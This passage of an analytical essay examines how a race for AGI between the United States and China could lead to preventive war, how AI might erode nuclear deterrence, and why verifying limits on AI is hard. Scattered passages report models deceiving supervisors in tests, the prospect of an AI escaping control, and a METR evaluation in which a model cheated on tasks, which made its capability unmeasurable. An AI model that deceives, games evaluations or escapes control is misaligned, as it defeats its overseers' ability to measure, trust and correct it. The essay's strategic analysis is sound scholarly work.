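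and the other expects −(1 − π)*D*. The danger is the same in both, so it has no effect on which role a state prefers. A state would rather go first whenever π*V* is greater than *I*.

Suppose AGI is worth 5, has an 80% chance of being safe and costs 1 to deploy, and each state would lose 20 in a disaster. A state expects to lose 1 if it deploys first and 4 if it lets its rival go first, so it deploys. If each state would lose 200 in a disaster, the expected losses are 37 from going first and 40 from waiting, so it still deploys. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the cases in which states deploy despite expecting a loss. In this example, the region covers AGI values from 1.25 to 6.25 when the disaster loss is 20, and from 1.25 to 51.25 when it is 200.

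Under nuclear deterrence, the worse a war would be, the stronger each state's reason to wait. In Tan's model, however, waiting gives a state no protection, because its rival will deploy anyway.

Most of the result depends on that assumption. If neither state deployed, each would get 0, which is better than the loss of 1 that the first to deploy expects. Both would therefore prefer to stop if each could be confident that the other would. Tan says the model by Abraham and colleagues describes the choice before a race begins, while his describes a race already under way. The two models are compatible. A large danger can lead states not to start racing, but it may do nothing to stop them once each is sure that the other will go ahead.

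Tan also assumes at first that AGI is equally likely to be safe whoever deploys it, but many people trust their own side more. Suppose a state thinks its own system is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 70%. It then expects going first to reduce the chance of disaster by ten percentage points, a gain of 2 if a disaster counts as a loss of 20. That gain is larger than the cost of deploying, so the state would go first even if AGI brought it no other benefit. A worse disaster would strengthen this motive, so the people most afraid of AI could have the most reason to hurry. Tan finds this reasoning in statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

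For the same reason, he doubts that a limited AI disaster would slow the race unless it led to new rules. He may underestimate the effect of such a disaster, because it would probably make a government less confident in its own developers, especially if one of them had caused it. This would weaken the motive to go first.

Tan's remedies would change what states gain and lose. In the example where a disaster causes a loss of 20, giving the loser about 44% of the value of AGI would keep states from deploying earlier than was good for both. Alternatively, the first state to deploy would forfeit a deposit of 40 if it had no independent safety certificate. Tan admits that no government could afford a deposit of twice the cost of a global catastrophe, though a smaller deposit might still help. Rival states would also need someone they both trusted to hold the money.

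### Do the governments believe in the danger?

The main objection to this view is that governments act on the danger they perceive, so even a very large danger will not restrain leaders who think it is small or imaginary. Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments judge the danger the same way, and they accept that different perceptions would change the game.

Suppose that A thinks *k* is 6 and B thinks it is 1. B will race whatever A does. If A knows this, it expects 0 from racing and −1.2 from taking care, so it races too, even though it would much rather that neither did. A would take care alone only if it put *k* above 12, and B would still race. An observer who saw both countries racing could wrongly conclude that neither was worried.

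Governments spoke most about catastrophic danger from AI in 2023 and 2024. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers to share the results of their safety tests with the federal government. The next month, twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, expressing concern about catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI. By May 2024, eleven countries and the European Union had agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes. Roussel and colleagues take these steps as a sign that fear of losing control has begun to shape policy. But signing a declaration or setting up an institute requires little sacrifice, and neither shows that a government would give up a lead.

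American officials have since become less receptive. Trump's attacks on a slowdown and Krishnan's dismissal of imminent AGI do not suggest much fear of losing control of AGI, though Bessent has acknowledged some shared risks. Trump shares the racers' view of the prize but does not accept the danger that Katzke and Futerman think must come with it. In the game, his position corresponds to a large gain from winning and a small *k*, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

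Chinese officials have also warned about AI, but not always about this danger. Chen Yixin warned about AI in hostile hands, which is a reason to keep AI under the party's control and perhaps to have better AI than anyone else. Planners who see AI as a technology like the steam engine have little reason either to fear losing control of it or to race for superintelligence. They might hold back even if they thought *k* was close to zero, so American leaders could not take their restraint as evidence that they shared a fear of disaster.

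The new dialogue between the two countries suggests that each takes some AI risks seriously enough to discuss them, but a government can want to prevent accidents or terrorism without thinking its own AI might escape control. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to treat superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence. That disbelief may increase the risk of disaster, but it may also reduce the risk of war, since these officials would see little reason to attack a rival's AI project.

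Evidence about this danger may be easier to share than evidence about a state's strength or intentions. A government cannot easily prove that it is peaceful, but its scientists can publish a test in which a model deceives its supervisors, and the rival's scientists can repeat the test on their own models rather than take the result on trust. They would have good reason to check, because each country gains if it can frighten the other into slowing down.

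Tests on today's models may not convince a sceptical government, which can say that its developers will fix the faults before they build anything more powerful. A system that escaped control would be the most convincing evidence. But Rendall and colleagues think that people could stop such a system only before it became superintelligent, and experts disagree about whether anyone would notice the problem in time.

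## The view that AI will not shift power fast enough to cause war

Powell argues that preventive war requires power to shift quickly, and by a large amount compared with what the war would destroy. Some scholars doubt that AI will shift power this way. They expect economies and armies to take decades to make full use of AI, and nuclear weapons to protect a country that falls behind. Either argument could be right without the other. For example, a superintelligent system might arrive suddenly and still be unable to protect its owner's cities from nuclear retaliation.

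### Why new technologies take so long to matter

Steam power, electricity and computing are general-purpose technologies, which can improve almost every part of an economy. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe wrote in *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (2020) that if AI follows the same path, countries will need decades and many further inventions to use it well. They also compared AI with electricity in *Engines of Power* (2021). According to *Grounded Scaling* (2026), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who call AI a "normal technology", likewise expect institutions and regulation to set the pace of adoption.

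Slow adoption makes a head start less valuable in war. Suppose full use of AI would raise a country's military strength from 100 to 150, and one country starts adopting it a year before its rival. If adoption takes 20 years at a steady rate, the leader is never more than 2.5 points stronger. If adoption takes one year, the leader is briefly 50 points stronger. Differences in the rate of adoption can matter more than the head start. If two countries start at the same time and one needs 20 years while the other needs 40, the faster one will be 25 points ahead after 20 years, but both governments will have had those 20 years to adjust.

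*One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, Fearon's chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), explains what causes the delay. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues produced the collection for RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. If an AI system invents a brilliant way to fight with swarms of drones, someone still has to build the factories and settle the details of production, and then the army has to learn to use the drones, which takes thousands more decisions. The people making them want different things and keep some of what they know to themselves, and a cleverer machine would not make them agree. Fearon therefore suspects that the largest military gains will go to whichever country best reorganises its arms industry around AI, and that this will depend more on its politics and institutions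 than on its AI models.

The defence analyst Paul Scharre objects to the phrase "arms race" for a related reason. Britain and Germany could count each other's battleships, but AI is used in many weapons, as well as in offices and factories, so counting models would not show which country was stronger. Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre, cited in the RAND collection, have described five separate AI races between the United States and China. A country could win some of these and lose others, which makes a single moment of defeat less likely. But whatever the rivalry is called, a government might fear a rival's lead in a general technology as much as its lead in battleships.

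Past technologies may be a poor guide to how quickly AI will spread because AI, unlike electricity, might speed up its own adoption by helping to design factories, write manuals and train staff. *Grounded Scaling* predicts a jump in progress once AI agents work in settings where software can reliably check their work, because each improvement would then make the next one easier. It accepts that smooth progress would instead support Narayanan and Kapoor. Some military uses also need very little adoption. An army may take years to reorganise around drones, but a spy agency that already breaks into foreign computers could start using a better model almost at once.

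### What nuclear weapons would still protect

Fearon's main argument, which does not depend on slow adoption, is that even superintelligence would probably not let a state conquer a rival with well-protected nuclear weapons. Before nuclear weapons, a state usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could do as it liked with the enemy's cities. The economist Thomas Schelling saw that nuclear weapons had removed this step, since a country could lose every battle and still destroy the victor's cities.

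North Korea shows how much protection nuclear weapons give. It has less than half of South Korea's population and 2% of China's, and its economy is tiny, yet Fearon considers it quite secure against invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads, but these have not helped it make North Korea give up its own. By this reasoning, a country that used AI to multiply its economy many times over still could not march into Beijing or Moscow.

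Fearon compares conflict without nuclear weapons to wrestling, which the stronger side usually wins. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can outbid the stronger one if it cares more, as it probably would if its survival were at stake.

Nuclear weapons give much less protection to territory that matters less to their owner. Drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and Fearon accepts that the first country to use AI well on the battlefield could make similar gains. He mentions that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. This exception is serious because many people think a war between the two countries is most likely to start there. He guesses that AI would generally help defenders on land, since attackers have to cross open ground,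 where sensors and accurate missiles make them easier to hit. If both sides could hack each other's military systems, each would also be less sure that its own attack would work.

Tan, whose model of an AGI race assumes that the winner dominates the loser completely, shows how much changes when the loser can retaliate. Let π be the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, *D* the cost to the attacker if it fails, and *I* the cost of launching it. The attacker does better to wait unless it values success at more than

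(*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π.

If launching a strike loses the attacker 1 unit of value and has a 10% chance of working, the strike is worthwhile only if success is worth more than 190 units when failure loses another 20, or more than 1,810 when failure loses another 200. If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed state could come second in AI and still refuse the winner's most extreme demands.

### What it would take to disarm a nuclear power

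Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, reach much the same conclusion as Fearon. In a 2025 interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, they described three ways to escape retaliation. A state could destroy all its enemy's weapons, cut the communications that carry the order to fire, or shoot down the missiles in flight.

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They can hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and radar barely penetrates seawater. Searchers rely mainly on sound, but modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could combine faint clues from sonar, from the disturbance that a steel hull makes in the earth's magnetic field, and from satellite images of wakes on the surface. Winter-Levy thinks finding submarines would still be very difficult. Covering the ocean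 would take an enormous number of sensors, some in waters where the enemy could sabotage them. The enemy could also jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines as decoys. China and Russia can keep their submarines close to home, where they are easier to protect. Fearon passes on a suggestion that, if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, countries could put missile submarines in large lakes, such as Superior and Baikal.

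The US Navy became good at following Soviet submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s. The submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the open Atlantic, and the Soviet Union was slow to respond. Even then, according to Winter-Levy, the United States was never able to disarm the Soviet Union.

Mobile missiles look easier for AI to find. China and Russia carry some of theirs on large trucks, which hide under bridges and in tunnels and move at night or under cloud. The United States probably already collects more images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study. AI could search this material and greatly reduce the area an attacker would need to bombard. But the defender can put netting over roads, build fake launchers and drive the real ones faster. In a crisis it could also shoot down satellites. Most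 of these measures are cheap, and Winter-Levy and Lalwani stress that a country does not need advanced AI to use them.

The attacker must also succeed against nearly every target at once. Suppose it has to destroy 60 submarines and mobile launchers and has a 99% chance against each. If these chances are independent, it has only a 55% chance of destroying them all. To be 99% sure of destroying all 60, it would need a failure rate of no more than about one in 6,000 per target. In practice, the chances would probably not be independent. A new method might find every submarine, or one trick the attacker had overlooked might hide them all. The decision to attack would then depend on whether a president trusted a method that nobody could test in advance on the enemy's whole arsenal.

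Missile defence must find and hit hundreds of objects travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound, in less than half an hour. AI could improve the calculations and help tell warheads from decoys, but it would need reliable data on decoys, which the enemy would want to hide or falsify. Decoys also tend to cost less than the interceptors wasted on them. Winter-Levy says that Washington has discussed a system costing about $3.5 trillion over 20 years, which might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Even a perfect shield would not stop every nuclear weapon, because some could arrive by other means. Russia is developing Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, partly in response to American missile defence. Fearon adds that, if smugglers can bring in large quantities of drugs, a desperate government might be able to smuggle in small bombs.

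The communications that control nuclear weapons are harder to assess. The American network has more than 150 separate systems, and some countries have command bunkers 700 metres underground. Winter-Levy thinks that AI-assisted hacking is the most plausible threat to these networks, although it might only delay a response while other weapons completed the attack. The attacker would have to test its software on a model of a secret network, and if the operation were discovered, that could start a war. Cutting communications may also fail to prevent retaliation. British submarines carry sealed letters with the prime minister's instructions in case Britain has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system to order retaliation automatically.

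### Does the attacker need to be perfect?

Fearon says AI would have to enable either a reliable disarming strike or a nearly perfect defence. But an attacker might combine imperfect versions of both. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* points out that a state with working missile defence may not need to destroy every enemy weapon on the ground. If a first strike destroyed 95% of 300 missiles and the defence stopped 80% of the remaining 15, three would get through on average.

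Whether limiting the damage from retaliation is good enough is a political question. Many academics think it makes little difference, because no prize would be worth losing even a few cities. American governments have long taken a different view, called damage limitation, which treats losing two cities as very different from losing twenty. Winter-Levy says that people who hold this view think the ability to limit damage makes American threats more believable. If so, AI could shift power in a crisis well before it made a disarming strike safe. Opponents of damage limitation would reply that trying to acquire this ability is dangerous because it would make the other side feel less secure.

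The sceptics also disagree about how strong a technical claim to make. Edward Geist of RAND argues that combining data from so many sensors may be beyond any computer that physics allows. Fearon relies on this argument, while Winter-Levy says he might not go that far. Fearon also points to limits that no amount of intelligence would remove. For example, if a general privately tosses a coin to choose where to attack, an AI system cannot know the result before the order goes out.

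Fearon thinks people cannot usefully discuss policy if they may imagine an AI with any power that the laws of physics permit. He admits that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash the people who control nuclear weapons, though he considers this fanciful. Rendall and colleagues are less confident, and suggest that people guessing whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas trying to work out how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a good reason not to be certain, but it doesn't help a government decide which threat to prepare for. Fearon's example of the coin toss is a real limit, while his other examples depend more on what engineers can now imagine.

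A powerful state might also try to get around nuclear weapons by coercing its rivals with economic pressure, propaganda or cyberattacks. Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that such coercion would give it complete control. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output, but they have little success in coercing it. The United States also lost to the Taliban despite having far better technology.

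Even if states keep the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, their efforts to preserve it could be dangerous. Missile trucks that drive faster have more accidents, and a government that fears losing contact with its forces may let lower-ranking officers decide to fire. Fearon accepts that such changes would bring risks and could lead to a new nuclear arms race. He worries even more that AI will help terrorists make biological weapons, a danger that gives the United States and China a reason to cooperate.

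### Would faster progress be safer?

In the same collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that a slow approach to AGI may be more dangerous than a fast one. She thinks states are most likely to blunder when they know something important is coming but can't tell how close a rival is to it. She compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were very unsure of each other and went through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster progress would shorten this period, provided each side could see roughly what the other was doing.

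Kreps also expects AGI itself to help. Leaders could use it to estimate the damage from economic sanctions or to judge whether a blockade was likely to escalate. Rival governments could run their own simulations, using agreed tests and formats, and compare the results without revealing how their systems worked. If they reached similar conclusions about a move's consequences, they would be less likely to misread each other.

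The benefit of a faster change depends on how it affects other risks. Suppose the period of doubt brings a 1% chance of war each year. The total chance is then about 18% over 20 years and about 5% over five. Shortening the period from 20 years to five would be worthwhile only if the faster change brought less than about a 14% chance of war from other causes.

One of those causes is the commitment problem, which better forecasts would not solve. If two governments ran the same simulation and learned that one would dominate the other within a year, the weaker one would have more reason to attack. Kreps does not address this case. Her argument is strongest if Fearon is right that AGI would not bring such dominance, because then a clearer view of the future should be reassuring.

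This view also depends on openness. Kreps assumes governments will be able to follow each other's test results and use of computing power. She accepts that a state with a temporary lead may prefer secrecy, and that a state could suffer if it is open and its rival is not. Miles Brundage, another contributor, thinks speed itself is the danger, because competitors in a hurry neglect safety and governments have too little time to handle the crises that follow.

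### How fast a lead could grow

Experts disagree about how fast AI will change the world. In September 2025, Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Kreps put full AGI 15 to 30 years away. Rendall and colleagues report that more than half of the AI experts in the 2023 survey thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. They also quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think a century's worth of progress in a decade is likely if developers keep expanding AI without agreeing to slow down.

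Brundage could be right about what AI can do and Ding about how long countries take to use it. Brundage notes that companies may not use AI for every task it can do, and some customers may still want a person involved.

The sceptics' view is hardest to defend for AI research, where developers can use a new model as soon as they have built it. Rendall and colleagues think that the early stages of an intelligence explosion may already be visible, because AI coding agents have become crucial to AI engineering. But heavy use of these agents does not show how much faster research is going. If writing code takes half of a project's time and AI makes that half ten times faster, the whole project becomes only about 1.8 times faster, and it would be only twice as fast even if the coding took no time. The rest of the time might go on deciding what to try, or on waiting for experiments to run on a limited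 number of chips. Progress would speed up much more if AI also took over those decisions and needed fewer experiments.

Fast progress would shift power between states only if one of them stayed ahead. Brundage doubts that any country could keep its rivals far behind, because the leading companies are not ready to stop skilled government spies from stealing their models. But a country with a tenth of its rival's computing power could run only about a tenth as many copies of a stolen model.

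Those who fear a sudden shift reply that self-improvement could turn a lead of a few months into a very large one. Suppose the leader is six months ahead when its AI becomes good enough to make research ten times faster. By the time its rival reaches that point, the leader has done another five years' worth of research at the old speed. The rival is still six months behind, but the gap in capability between the two countries' systems has grown tenfold. The gap will keep growing if the leader's research continues to speed up.

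A six-month lead might be too short to use. Winter-Levy says the outcome depends on whether the leader can turn AI into a military advantage faster than its rivals can respond. Sensors across an ocean or a large missile defence system would take years to build, and rivals would see them. An AI system that found missile trucks in images the government already had would need little construction, and the other side might never learn that it existed. Winter-Levy and Lalwani therefore take very fast progress seriously, and think it could leave one side vulnerable for short periods. But they expect leaders to stay cautious even after the technical obstacles are gone. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union when no other country had nuclear weapons, and leaders would be risking their own cities on a system they had never used.

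Slow institutions also hold back the defender. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of America's first Columbia-class submarine. Construction began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the class is due to serve until late in the century. If AI made research ten times faster, science could make more than a century's worth of progress while a navy built one submarine. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that nuclear weapons protect a country only temporarily, and that a country without comparable AI would eventually be unable to keep its deterrent working. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, likewise thinks AI-assisted research could make a disarming strike practical. Fearon's case therefore depends a good deal on cheap countermeasures such as decoys, which a country can produce much faster than submarines.

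The other reply is that leaders act on the shift they fear, whatever its true size. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that the mere impression that a rival can find a country's nuclear weapons could undermine deterrence. Fearon allows that a shorter path to AGI could produce more panic. But fear can also restrain an attacker, which has to worry that it has missed a submarine. Governments can strengthen that worry by hiding more of their missiles and disconnecting their nuclear controls from other networks before anyone has a breakthrough. Starting this work during a crisis could look like preparation for war.

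## What rivals can learn about each other's AI

A government that fears a shift in power has to guess how strong its rival's AI is and how quickly that AI is improving. A wrong guess can lead to a war that neither side would have fought if both had known the truth. Rivals could reduce this risk by letting each other inspect their AI systems, but a close enough inspection may also let a rival copy them.

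### Why a strong state cannot simply say so

In the earlier example, A and B disputed a province worth 1, and a war would cost each of them 0.1. Suppose A has built a new military AI. A would win a war with probability 0.8 if the AI works and 0.6 if it doesn't. A knows whether it works, but B doesn't and puts the chance at 30%. B makes one offer, and A either accepts it or fights.

A strong A expects 0.7 from fighting and a weak A expects 0.5. If B offers 0.7, A accepts either way and B keeps 0.3. If B offers 0.5, a weak A accepts and B keeps 0.5, but a strong A fights, which leaves B with an expected 0.1. Since there is a 70% chance that A is weak, the lower offer gives B an average of 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.38. B therefore does better with the lower offer, despite the 30% chance of war.

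B would make the safe offer only if it thought A was more than 50% likely to be strong. B gambles more readily when the AI adds more to A's chance of winning. If a working system raised that chance from 0.5 to 0.9, B would gamble unless it thought A was more than two-thirds likely to be strong. B gambles less readily when war is more destructive. With the original odds and a loss of 0.4 to each side from war, B would gamble only if it thought A was less than 20% likely to be strong.

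A strong A can't solve this by announcing that its AI works, because a weak A could make the same claim and would gain 0.2 if B believed it. Proof would help, but providing it may put A at a disadvantage. Suppose that once B knows the truth, the two split equally what they save by avoiding war. A strong A that could prove its strength without any disadvantage to itself would then get 0.8, compared with 0.7 from fighting. But if B learned enough from the proof to cut A's chance of winning by more than ten percentage points, A would do better to keep its secret and fight.

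### What satellites and spies can see

The physical side of AI is hard to hide. A large data centre can use as much electricity as a city, and its power lines and cooling equipment show up in satellite pictures. Analysts can combine these pictures with public records to estimate how many chips a site holds.

Satellite images don't reveal what a data center's chips are doing. The building looks the same from above whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions, and a better training method doesn't change its appearance. If a government counts its rival's chips correctly but doesn't know that the rival has found a method that needs only a quarter as many for the same result, it will underestimate the rival's effective computing power by a factor of four. Satellite images also can't reveal models that a company uses internally but has not released, or a government's plans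 for them.

Commercial competition leads AI companies to reveal some of what their models can do, because they have to impress customers and investors. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, expect companies to keep publicising their breakthroughs for this reason. But foreign governments will learn less from these announcements if companies start keeping their best models to themselves for longer.

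Spies can fill some of the gaps in what rivals know. Delaney expects China to follow technical developments inside American AI projects because those projects have weak security. China might still miss a sudden improvement in algorithms, though that would be surprising given how steady progress has been. It might also have accurate reports but misread them, since predicting what a new technology will do is much harder than tracking it.

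Spying on AI also differs from spying on ships or missiles, because someone with enough access to read a model's test results may be able to steal the model. Security that keeps thieves out therefore leaves rival governments less informed. Delaney points out that people who want the threat of sabotage to keep the peace should oppose the highest level of security at AI companies, so that rivals can see what the companies are doing. Few companies would leave their most valuable property exposed to reassure a foreign government.

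### When the developer does not know either

Even people with far better access than a spy can struggle to say how capable a model is. METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, measures each model's time horizon. A model with a one-hour time horizon completes half of the tasks that would take a skilled person an hour. In June, METR (2026) published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. R&D World reported that OpenAI had let METR examine the model before release, including the raw reasoning it writes out while working. The model cheated on the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated.

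The time horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, as it usually does, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, or more than five working years. METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement.

The result was at the limit of what METR's tasks can measure, and harder tasks might narrow the range. A time horizon on such tasks is also only distantly related to the chance of winning a war. But a Chinese analyst judging the same model from outside would have had much less evidence.

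Fearon's mechanism requires one side to know more than the other. If A knew no more than B about whether its AI worked, both would put A's chance of winning at 0.66 and would accept any division that gave A between 0.56 and 0.76, so shared ignorance need not cause a war. In practice, one side probably does know more, because a developer has run many more tests on its own model than any foreigner has. Poor measurement reduces the developer's advantage, but it also makes the gap harder to close, because a government can't prove how strong its AI is if its own experts can't measure it.

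### What inspectors learn by accident

Arms races are as puzzling as wars, since both sides could agree on the likely result and save the money. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states seldom let each other's inspectors in because inspectors who see enough to rule out cheating often see other things too, including weaknesses that their own government could exploit. Fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation, is not enough by itself, since a state can remove its rival's fear by giving inspectors enough access.

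Inspections under an agreement must therefore be close enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that the inspecting side would rather use what it has learned than keep the agreement. As a simplified example, suppose that a state would gain 20 by cheating undetected and lose 5 if caught. It will comply if the chance of detection is above 80%. If inspections that reach 70% already reveal enough to make an attack tempting, no agreement can work. If the gain from cheating were 95, as it might be when the prize is a decisive strategic advantage, the chance of detection would have to be above 95%.

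In Coe and Vaynman's model, two states could always find a level of inspection that deterred cheating, however tempting it was, if inspection revealed only whether they were complying. A larger gain from cheating matters because it requires closer inspection, which exposes other secrets.

This problem had serious consequences for Iraq. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the Special Security Office. That office was responsible for hiding weapons, but it also guarded Saddam, whom the United States was trying to have overthrown. The CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact people plotting a coup. Senior American officials took Iraq's obstruction as a sign that it had weapons to hide. Coe and Vaynman conclude that there would have been no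 war in 2003 without this trade-off between proving disarmament and protecting Saddam, but it is hard to be sure because Washington already wanted him gone. The case still shows that a refusal proves little. If Beijing turned down inspections of its data centres, it might be hiding a superintelligence project, or it might fear what else the inspectors would find.

States have sometimes avoided the trade-off by limiting things they could watch without inspectors. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s covered large warships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could see them. Britain resisted inspections of its other forces partly because inspectors would have seen how low its stocks of war material were. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded once states could count missile silos by satellite.

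At other times, negotiators have found ways to limit what inspectors see. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to enforce a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised it could not accept such inspections itself. The 1987 treaty instead allowed a sensor at a missile factory that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

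### Where AI falls among military technologies

Some technologies make this trade-off much harder than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) classifies 24 kinds of military technology by how easily an observer can tell their military uses from their civilian ones, and by how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use them. The first depends on what the technology looks like, how developers build it, where users deploy it, and how quickly they could convert it to the other use. The second matters because inspectors of a widely used technology will come across many unrelated secrets.

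| | **Narrow use** | **Wide use** |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian versions look different** | Long-range ballistic missiles. Technology puts few obstacles in the way of an agreement. | Warships and aircraft. States avoid intrusive inspections but can manage with their own intelligence or limited access. |
| **They look alike** | Nuclear technology. Inspections have to be intrusive, but they reveal little else. | Drones, cyber weapons and space systems. Close inspection is both necessary and dangerous. |

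Vaynman and Volpe call the last of these combinations the "dead zone", and found that states had reached agreements on almost none of the technologies in it. Their classification helps explain why agreements on nuclear technology have succeeded and agreements on drones have not, although both technologies are hard to tell from their civilian forms. They don't claim that technology decides the outcome, and politics may explain some of the failures.

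Their 2025 chapter places AI in the dead zone as well. A drone network that monitors crops could scout a battlefield after minor changes. The chapter therefore rejects the popular idea of an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. An inspector in a nuclear power station learns almost nothing about the host country's army, but one checking an advanced model properly would probably need to see its algorithms, its training data and how the country used it.

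### Can anyone verify limits on AI?

This classification treats AI as a single technology, but its parts differ. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing nuclear material for bombs with a ban on turning it into weapons. Producing the material takes a few large plants and a lot of time, while turning it into a weapon is a small job that a government could do quickly on any of its military bases. Large collections of chips are more like the plants, and the models that run on them are more like the weapons.

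By this reasoning, compliance would be easier to verify under Abecassis's 2025 proposal, which draws the line at making or gathering advanced chips, than under Hendrycks and Khoja's, which draws it at fully automated AI research. Inspectors could count chips without examining any model. But they would still learn where the chips were and how they were powered, which a government that had threatened sabotage would want to know. A fixed limit on chips would also become less effective as developers found methods that needed fewer of them.

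Governments could add something like the missile factory's sensor, a device that reported whether a data centre was training a large model without revealing the model. Researchers have looked for technical ways to limit what inspectors learn. Each government would have to trust that the other had not tampered with the device and that it sent back no other information. An independent body could run it, but Iraq's experience gives governments reason to worry about who would really be working for that body.

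Comparing test results, as Kreps suggests, would reveal less than inspecting the models. The results would also depend heavily on the scoring rules, as METR's three answers for one model show. A government could choose rules that made its AI look weak to reassure a rival, or strong to intimidate one. The American and Chinese officials due to discuss model testing would first have to agree on basic rules, such as what counts as cheating.

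Vaynman and Volpe would try to keep military AI recognisable rather than limit AI. They propose an "AI cartel", in which leading states and companies agree that weapons will use distinct hardware, separate networks or digital watermarks that civilian systems lack. Companies might join to win government contracts or keep access to valuable markets. In the 1960s, the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way, but by the 1970s the missiles were in underground silos and the rockets stood in the open, so outsiders could easily tell them apart.

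Missile silos are an imperfect precedent for watermarking military AI, because silos helped missiles survive an attack and so each superpower had its own reason to use them. A watermark doesn't benefit the army that uses it, so a government that wanted to cheat would leave it out. Inspectors would then again have to search civilian systems for hidden weapons. Separate networks are more promising, because armies want those for security anyway.

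The cartel would also do little about a company that built superintelligence for sale. The company's system would be correctly labelled civilian, but other states might fear it as much as a military one. Vaynman and Volpe assume that no country will gain a decisive lead, so this is a smaller problem for them than for anyone who expects a commitment problem.

### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

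Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) find in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that better information can make a race more reckless, even if states can get it safely. In their model, two states with different capabilities compete to build a dangerous technology. Each chooses how much capability to give up for safety. The winner then deploys the technology, and any disaster harms both states equally.

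Much depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how likely a small lead is to bring victory. A state that leads by *d*, after accounting for the resources used for safety, wins with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−*md*</sup>), where *m* measures decisiveness. With a lead of 0.2, it wins 55% of the time when *m* is 1, 77% when *m* is 6 and 98% when *m* is 20.

If the states can see each other's capabilities, a large gap reduces the pressure to rush. The leader has room to be careful, and the follower has little to gain by hurrying. If they discover that they are close, both cut corners on safety. Suppose the race is as decisive as possible, and winning safely is worth 1 while losing to a rival that succeeds safely is worth 0.1. The winner's chance of avoiding a disaster is then the gap in capability divided by 0.9, capped at 100%. A gap of 0.45 gives a 50% chance, and a gap of 0.09 gives 10%.

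If each state knows only its own capability, a strong one assumes it is probably ahead and takes more care, while a weak one takes more risks. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that openness is safer than this secrecy unless the race is very decisive (*m* above 6 for the values they plot). The risk of disaster also grows if the loser tests its own system along the way, because its haste can then cause one too.

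They also find that states are at least as safe when they don't know even their own capabilities, because neither state can tell whether cutting corners would help. METR's difficulties suggest that AI developers are partly in this position, although they surely know more about their own models than the states in this version know about their own capabilities. Better tests might therefore make developers less cautious, contrary to the hope that measurement will reduce the danger.

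Cases from the Cold War illustrate the model. In 1957, Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping that the Americans would give up. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles as fast as it could. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. The Soviet satellite Sputnik, also launched in 1957, was a public demonstration in a close race, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and set off no race. A few chosen cases can't confirm a model, and the space race involved little of the shared danger that the model is about.

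The model also leaves out war. In it, a follower that learns it is hopelessly behind gives up, and everyone is safer. In Powell's model, a follower that learns the same thing could have a reason to attack before the leader grows stronger. If America's lead were large, publishing the details might make American developers more careful, but it might also give China's leaders more reason to consider sabotage.

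### Missiles can be shown without being copied

A missile test is convincing because a country without a working missile can't fake the flight. Foreign radars can track the missile and measure how far it flies, but watching it doesn't teach engineers how to build one. A visitor can also count the missiles on a base without acquiring any.

A rival that gets an AI model's files can run a copy that works as well as the original, if it has enough chips. Letting the rival only use the model is safer, but the rival can train its own model on the answers. Some of the most alarming abilities also lose their value when demonstrated, as Japan's war plan would have if Japan had revealed it in 1904. If a government proves that its AI can break into a power grid by breaking into one, the grid's owner learns which flaw to repair.

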